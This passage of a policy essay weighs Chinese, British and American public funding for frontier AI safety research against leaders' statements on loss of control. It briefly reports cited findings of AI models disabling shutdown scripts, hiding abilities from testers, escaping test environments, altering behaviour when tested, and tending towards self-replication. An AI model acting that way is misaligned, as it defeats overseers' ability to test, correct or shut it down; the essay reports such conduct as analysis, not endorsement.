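Assuming federal spending on AI research has doubled since 2020, the share falls to 0.6 percent. It halves again if only half of CAISI's work is safety research. The center's planned work includes testing models for cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, which fits the narrow definition. But Gates and Szakal also list speeding up American innovation, spreading American AI abroad and analysing China's best models. The $11 million excludes safety grants from other federal agencies, which would raise the share.

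CAISI could soon grow. The administration requested $28.0 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, two and a half times as much, while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by 28 percent, not counting projects that Congress added. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the proposal favours AI and quantum research, and predicts that Congress will change it significantly. If CAISI received the full $28 million, the American share would be 2.8 percent, based on the 2020 research total.

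| Country | Safety money | AI research money, including safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, two grant calls for 2025, narrow definition | 0–3 million yuan | 83–95 million yuan | 0–4% |
| Britain, grants only, per year | £5–26 million | £405–426 million | 1.2–6.2% |
| Britain, with £50 million of in-house work (assumption) | £61 million | £461 million | 13% |
| United States, CAISI only, per year | $5.5–11 million | $1–2 billion | 0.3–1.1% |

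Britain probably devotes the largest share of its public AI research money to safety, especially if the institute's own work counts. It is unclear whether China or the United States devotes the larger share. The Chinese row covers only two funding calls, while the British total covers a main research funder and the American total covers most of the federal government, so a single Chinese project could change the result.

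The 0.7 percent estimated for China doesn't belong in this table. It includes state money for chips and company shares, which the British and American totals leave out. It also includes university salaries, which Britain and the United States pay too but don't report as safety spending.

### What private money changes

Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, especially in the United States, so a government's safety share is weak evidence of how the whole country divides its AI money between capability and safety. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan from all investors in the first half of 2026, nearly 18 times the middle estimate of full-year state funding for AI capability. Some of that money came from the state, but most of the gap would remain if it were excluded.

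An invented example shows why the size of the private sector matters. Two governments each spend $10 billion a year on AI, with 1 percent for safety. Companies spend $40 billion in the first country and $990 billion in the second, with 2 percent for safety in both. If each government raises its own share to a third, the national share changes as follows:

First country: from 1.8 to 8.3 percent

Second country: from 2.0 to 2.3 percent

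The same state decision has a large effect in the first country and almost none in the second, which the United States more closely resembles. The United States could therefore have a low government share and still do a large amount of safety research, most of it inside companies. A change in CAISI's budget would barely alter the national total. The Chinese state has more influence over its country's total, though perhaps less than the first country's government does.

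Private companies in China appear to spend little on safety research. If ten leading companies each had five to ten people working on it, they would together spend 50 to 100 million yuan ($7–14 million) a year, excluding large-scale computing. This assumes both the number of companies and a cost of 1 million yuan per person. The middle estimate for state spending is higher, at 120 million yuan. Company teams also choose different problems from university groups. CMLKevin and Sun report that Chinese laboratories put too few people on finding flaws in the tasks used to train models, because project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities and are reluctant to accept delays.

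Private money can also enter a government's figures directly. OpenAI's gift makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and including it would raise Britain's middle share from 2.6 to 3.3 percent.

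## Whether the spending contradicts the speeches

A low safety share would show that frontier safety research is not a funding priority for the Chinese state, but not that China's leaders are insincere, because they promised to keep AI under human control and never said how much they would spend on research. The middle estimate of 0.7 percent fits at least four explanations. The speeches may be meant mainly for foreigners, the state may rely on rules more than research, it may expect companies to pay for the research, or its concern may be too recent to have affected the budget.

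More than one of these could be true. But they predict different spending, so future budgets could help to tell them apart.

### Speeches for foreigners

Some American analysts doubt that Beijing's safety diplomacy is serious. Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), thinks the Chinese government used AI talks under President Biden mainly to gather information about the United States. She says Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

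If they are right, the spending shows China's real priority and the speeches are meant to win influence abroad. CnAISDA fits this explanation, since it mainly represents China in talks with foreigners and had no budget of its own in 2025. Speaking up for safety also costs little, and it could make China look more responsible than the United States even if China funded no laboratories. According to Concordia AI, a Chinese vice foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI must stay under human control at all times. At the same meeting, a White House official rejected any central international control of AI.

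ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* includes a similar account from the American side of the Biden-era talks. China at first gave the subject "a cold shoulder", but changed its approach after realising that other countries wanted the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose.

Beijing's response to calls for an AI slowdown seems to support the sceptics. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow worldwide, with China's cooperation. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China would not accept a pause shaped by American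 firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, 2026, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*).

But along with a slowdown, Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that democracies would stay as far ahead as possible. A government that truly feared losing control of AI could still refuse those terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington limits China's computing power. Trump had also played down the idea of a slowdown the day before Guo spoke, so Beijing was not turning down an offer from the American government.

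The best evidence against this explanation is the safety framework that Chinese officials wrote for Chinese companies. TC260 released the third version on the same day as Guo's remarks, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real systems. It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, so its drafters can't have written it in reply to Amodei. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

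The framework also shows the limits of that common ground. It makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues say frontier safety ranks below AI development and economic growth in China. That ranking fits the evidence better than insincerity does, because a government can worry about a risk and still care more about growth.

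Funding for safety research that brings no diplomatic benefit, such as a multi-year grant programme on loss of control announced only in Chinese, would count against the claim that the speeches are only for foreigners. No such programme is known. New money for conferences and for the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would support the claim.

Hart suggests watching whether China sends technical experts to the talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported an agreement in May, and the talks resumed afterwards.

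### Rules instead of research

The state can also try to control AI by regulating companies, which costs much less than running laboratories. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, discusses this regulation in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, considered China's testing requirements for public AI products stronger than any American requirement at the time.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that a company must send documents to a central registry and pass a security assessment before it offers an AI service to the public. Leia Wang, now at the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters that regulators have shifted their focus this year from what AI says to what it does.

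A state that relied on rules could have a low safety share even if it enforced them well. Suppose state testers checked 20 leading models a year for loss of control, and each check took five people six months at a yearly cost of 500,000 yuan each (all assumptions):

20 × 5 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 25 million yuan ($3.6 million)

Adding this to safety funding would raise the middle share from 0.7 to only 0.9 percent.

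The harder question is whether the rules deal with loss of control. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | Main subjects | Loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and generative AI rules, 2022–2023 | Political content, registration, security assessment | No | Binding |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Harmful content, data leaks, cyberattacks | No | Guidance |
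| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Support for AI research and computing, ethics, risk monitoring | No | Law, but no new duties for developers |
| CAICT's safety benchmark, February 2026 | Content, attacks, applications, agents | In one of six parts | Voluntary |
| Guidelines for AI agents, May 2026 | Data poisoning, system vulnerabilities | Everyday failures | Guidance |
| TC260's third framework, September 2026 | Models, data, agents, robots, cyberattacks | Yes | Guidance |
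| AI law announced in November 2026 | Not published | Unknown | Binding once passed |

The binding rules mainly cover content, while loss of control appears in guidance and voluntary tests. The emergency guidelines illustrate these priorities. They sort incidents into four levels, and Concordia AI's example of the most serious is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

Guidance can still matter. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!") that TC260's framework is not compulsory, but regulators can measure companies against it.

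Technical standards have a similar balance. The state market regulator says China has led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover common foundations, including security and trustworthiness. A separate guideline on the risks of generative AI addresses deepfakes and model tampering.

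TC260's plans for agent standards come closer to addressing loss of control. They focus on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but also include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 wants to prioritise six of the eight proposed standards over the next one to two years.

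China has no national law specifically on AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. In March the justice minister had promised only to speed up the study of such legislation.

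Covering the whole life cycle would fill a large gap. Current rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the release of open models, according to a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI. Its writers include employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both release open models, yet they also suggest more caution with frontier models. Under these exemptions, a laboratory could train a model that deceives its developers and use it internally without going through the checks for public services. Checks that begin only when a model is offered to the public may come too late to prevent a loss of control.

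Rules can't replace research, mainly because regulators can enforce only what someone knows how to test. TC260's framework warns that inadequate safety training leaves models unable to absorb safety rules, and that some models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A law that required tests would let such models through until researchers developed better tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar weakness in the previous framework, which warned that criminals could train malicious models from open ones but proposed only that developers strengthen their assessments.

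Remler doesn't think these rules are about safety in the Western sense at all, and calls them "an instrument of political control". The content rules support his view. But Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a wish for political control can also be a reason to fear uncontrolled AI. Officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's power. Some tools, such as the authorities' access to training data and model parameters, could serve both political control and protection against uncontrolled AI. A question bank on socialist values could serve only political control, because it doesn't show whether a model would resist being shut down.

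If the state relies on rules to control frontier AI, its spending on inspectors, testing centres and standards for severe risks should be rising, even if research grants stay flat. A testing budget that stayed flat or went only to content checks would count against this explanation. No testing budget is public, but CAICT had announced tests of frontier AI, though it did not give dates for all of them.

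### Leaving safety to companies

Private companies build most of China's leading models, so the state may expect them to pay for safety. TC260's framework calls for clear safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. Wen adds that companies have a commercial reason to follow the framework, because doing so can win users' trust.

ByteDance has made the clearest investment so far. Its AI research team, Seed, set up an Alignment and Preparedness department in October 2026. The department is the first of its kind at a frontier AI laboratory in China, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The department's research areas include agent safety and the risk that models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

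ByteDance Seed's new AGI safety department is hiring its first ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to ifeng's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) ("ByteDance's Seed Sets Up New AGI Safety Department"). The researchers will write rules for how models should behave, look for better safety methods at each stage of training, and build systems to detect and block unfamiliar risks.

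Assuming each researcher costs 1 million yuan a year, ten would cost 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), about a twelfth of the middle estimate for all state-funded frontier safety research. Computing could cost much more. Seed has promised the team resources to match those for frontier model research, but gave no figure.

Thorbecke lists other recent steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of frontier risks.
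- DeepSeek asked an outside evaluator to study the risk of people losing control of its V4 Pro model.
- Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of its latest Kimi model.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages.

These steps depart from past practice. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers provided a safety report with 3.6 percent of them, or about 31.

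The state requires much less than these companies have done. They must register public services, pass the security assessment and keep political content within the rules. The emergency guidelines add response teams, drills and reports to regulators after serious incidents. But no known rule requires a company to hire alignment researchers, publish a safety report or spend a minimum amount on safety research.

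In December 2024, 17 companies signed voluntary commitments that closely follow the promises AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them.

The article also notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments. A reader commenting under the article disputes that this is significant, because the second round was a plan for future work and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first. Even if the comment is right, the disclosure was the company's own account of its progress.

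Officials may not need written requirements to influence companies. Tse says the technology and policy worlds are closely connected in China's AI cities, while in the United States he sees a wide gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. Private pressure from officials could have caused some of this year's changes, though there is no direct evidence of it.

Companies have most reason to pay for safety work that helps them sell products, which is the main weakness of relying on them. Seed says safety and alignment determine whether models can be used at scale. A study of ways that much more advanced systems might deceive people would bring a company little immediate revenue, and competitors could use the published results for free. Governments usually fund basic research for this reason.

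State money for companies comes without safety conditions, which also counts against this explanation. None of the seven compute voucher schemes requires recipients to do any safety work, although a city could easily add such a condition. State investors put about 28.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek in October 2026. One percent of that would be:

28.5 billion × 0.01 = 285 million yuan ($41 million)

This is more than twice the middle estimate of a year's state funding for frontier safety research. DeepSeek had more offers than it needed, so the investors may not have been able to insist on a safety condition. The vouchers are a fairer test of whether the spending contradicts the speeches, because the state sets their terms.

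### A late start

The concern could also be real but too recent to show up in budgets. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described China as investing heavily in AI and having begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. The shift from a "cold shoulder" to regular talks with the United States also suggests leaders' views have changed.

The table compares the dates of the main statements with what the state funded or set up.

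| Period | Statements | Grants and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | None | NSFC call with one direction on alignment |
| September 2024 | TC260's first framework warns that AI could compete for control | None |
| January–February 2025 | Ding Xuexiang warns of unchecked competition | NSFC guide without alignment; two-year grants from another call that includes safety; CnAISDA |
| July 2025 | Action Plan asks countries to invest in safety research | Shanghai AI Lab publishes frontier tests |
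| January–March 2026 | Xi raises loss of control over future technologies | NSFC guide without alignment; CAICT's new benchmark; TC260's AI safety group |
| June–July 2026 | Xi speaks of loss of control of AI | Major Program task on scientific hallucinations |
| September–November 2026 | TC260's third framework; *Qiushi* essay; plans for an AI law | No new grants known |

New bodies and tests appeared within months of the early warnings, but grants did not follow the same pattern. The state offered money for alignment in 2023, before most of the statements, and then left the subject out of the NSFC's next two AI guides. If officials had begun responding to Ding's warning in January 2025, the guide published a year later should have reflected it.

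The explanation is more plausible if the delay is measured from Xi's own words, because officials have more reason to change a programme after a speech by Xi than after a warning by a vice premier. On that basis, the state has not yet had time to respond, since the NSFC's next AI guide is due in early 2027.

Still, the state can move money quickly when it wants to. It set up Big Fund III in May 2024 and put 60 billion yuan of the fund's capital into a new AI fund eight months later.

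The number of safety groups also grew before the budgets did. Concordia AI counted 11 in spring 2024 and about 31 in the 2025 edition of its report, according to Tse, though the criteria may have differed. Most of this growth seems to have come before Xi spoke about loss of control, so it can't be a response to his speeches.

If the NSFC and Major Program guides for 2027 and 2028 include no research direction on alignment or loss of control, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that funding is simply delayed. A single new project would only weakly support that explanation, because it would add little money. The NSFC offered 3 to 5 million yuan for its larger AI projects in 2026. Spread over three years, one project of that size would add only about 1 percent a year to the middle estimate of safety funding.

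### Is safety research cheap?

A small share would matter less if good safety research cost little, and some of it does. Shanghai AI Lab placed AI agents in two situations that might lead them to copy themselves, including a cut to their computing resources. Concordia AI reported that more than half of the 21 models tended towards uncontrolled replication. The lab could use existing models without training a new one. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University took a similar approach with five open models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control, according to Thorbecke.

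Research on how to train safer models costs more, because testing a new method can mean training a model several times. Suppose state-funded groups ran 20 such experiments a year, with 5 million yuan of computing for each (both assumptions):

20 × 5 million = 100 million yuan ($14 million)

An additional 100 million yuan would raise the middle estimate of safety funding from 120 million to 220 million yuan and the share from 0.7 to 1.3 percent. A much better equipped field could therefore still have a share close to 1 percent, so the share alone can't show whether safety research has enough money.

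Other evidence suggests the spending doesn't match the speeches. Fu Jie and Nick Corvino both described a shortage of money. Concordia AI found safety against loss of control was stagnating, though more money might not have changed that.

If safety research is cheap, underfunding it is also harder to excuse. Tripling safety funding from the middle estimate would cost the state another 240 million yuan ($35 million) a year, or 0.4 percent of the national AI fund's capital.

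### Chips and data centres

Hardware is so expensive that it would dominate any country's total spending on AI, whatever its leaders thought about safety. This is a good objection to the 0.7 percent figure, and removing the hardware shows how much difference it makes. The middle estimate of capability funding is 16.9 billion yuan, which includes 6.6 billion for AI chips and 1.1 billion for computing subsidies. Without them, 9.2 billion remains:

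0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 9.2) = 1.3 percent

The share nearly doubles but is still small. It might rise further if the national AI fund's spending on computing power were known and could also be excluded.

Hardware spending also distorts comparisons with the United States, where companies pay for most AI data centres and those costs don't appear in the federal budget.

Research grants don't pay for chip factories or large data centres, so the cost of hardware can't explain how little of this money goes to safety. Under the narrow definition, safety received no more than about 4 percent of the money in the two grant calls for 2025, and the main AI guides for 2026 contain no direction on safety. Scientists may have won general grants for safety projects they proposed themselves, but the state did not ask for the research that its leaders' warnings seem to call for. This omission is harder to reconcile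 with the speeches than the 0.7 percent is.
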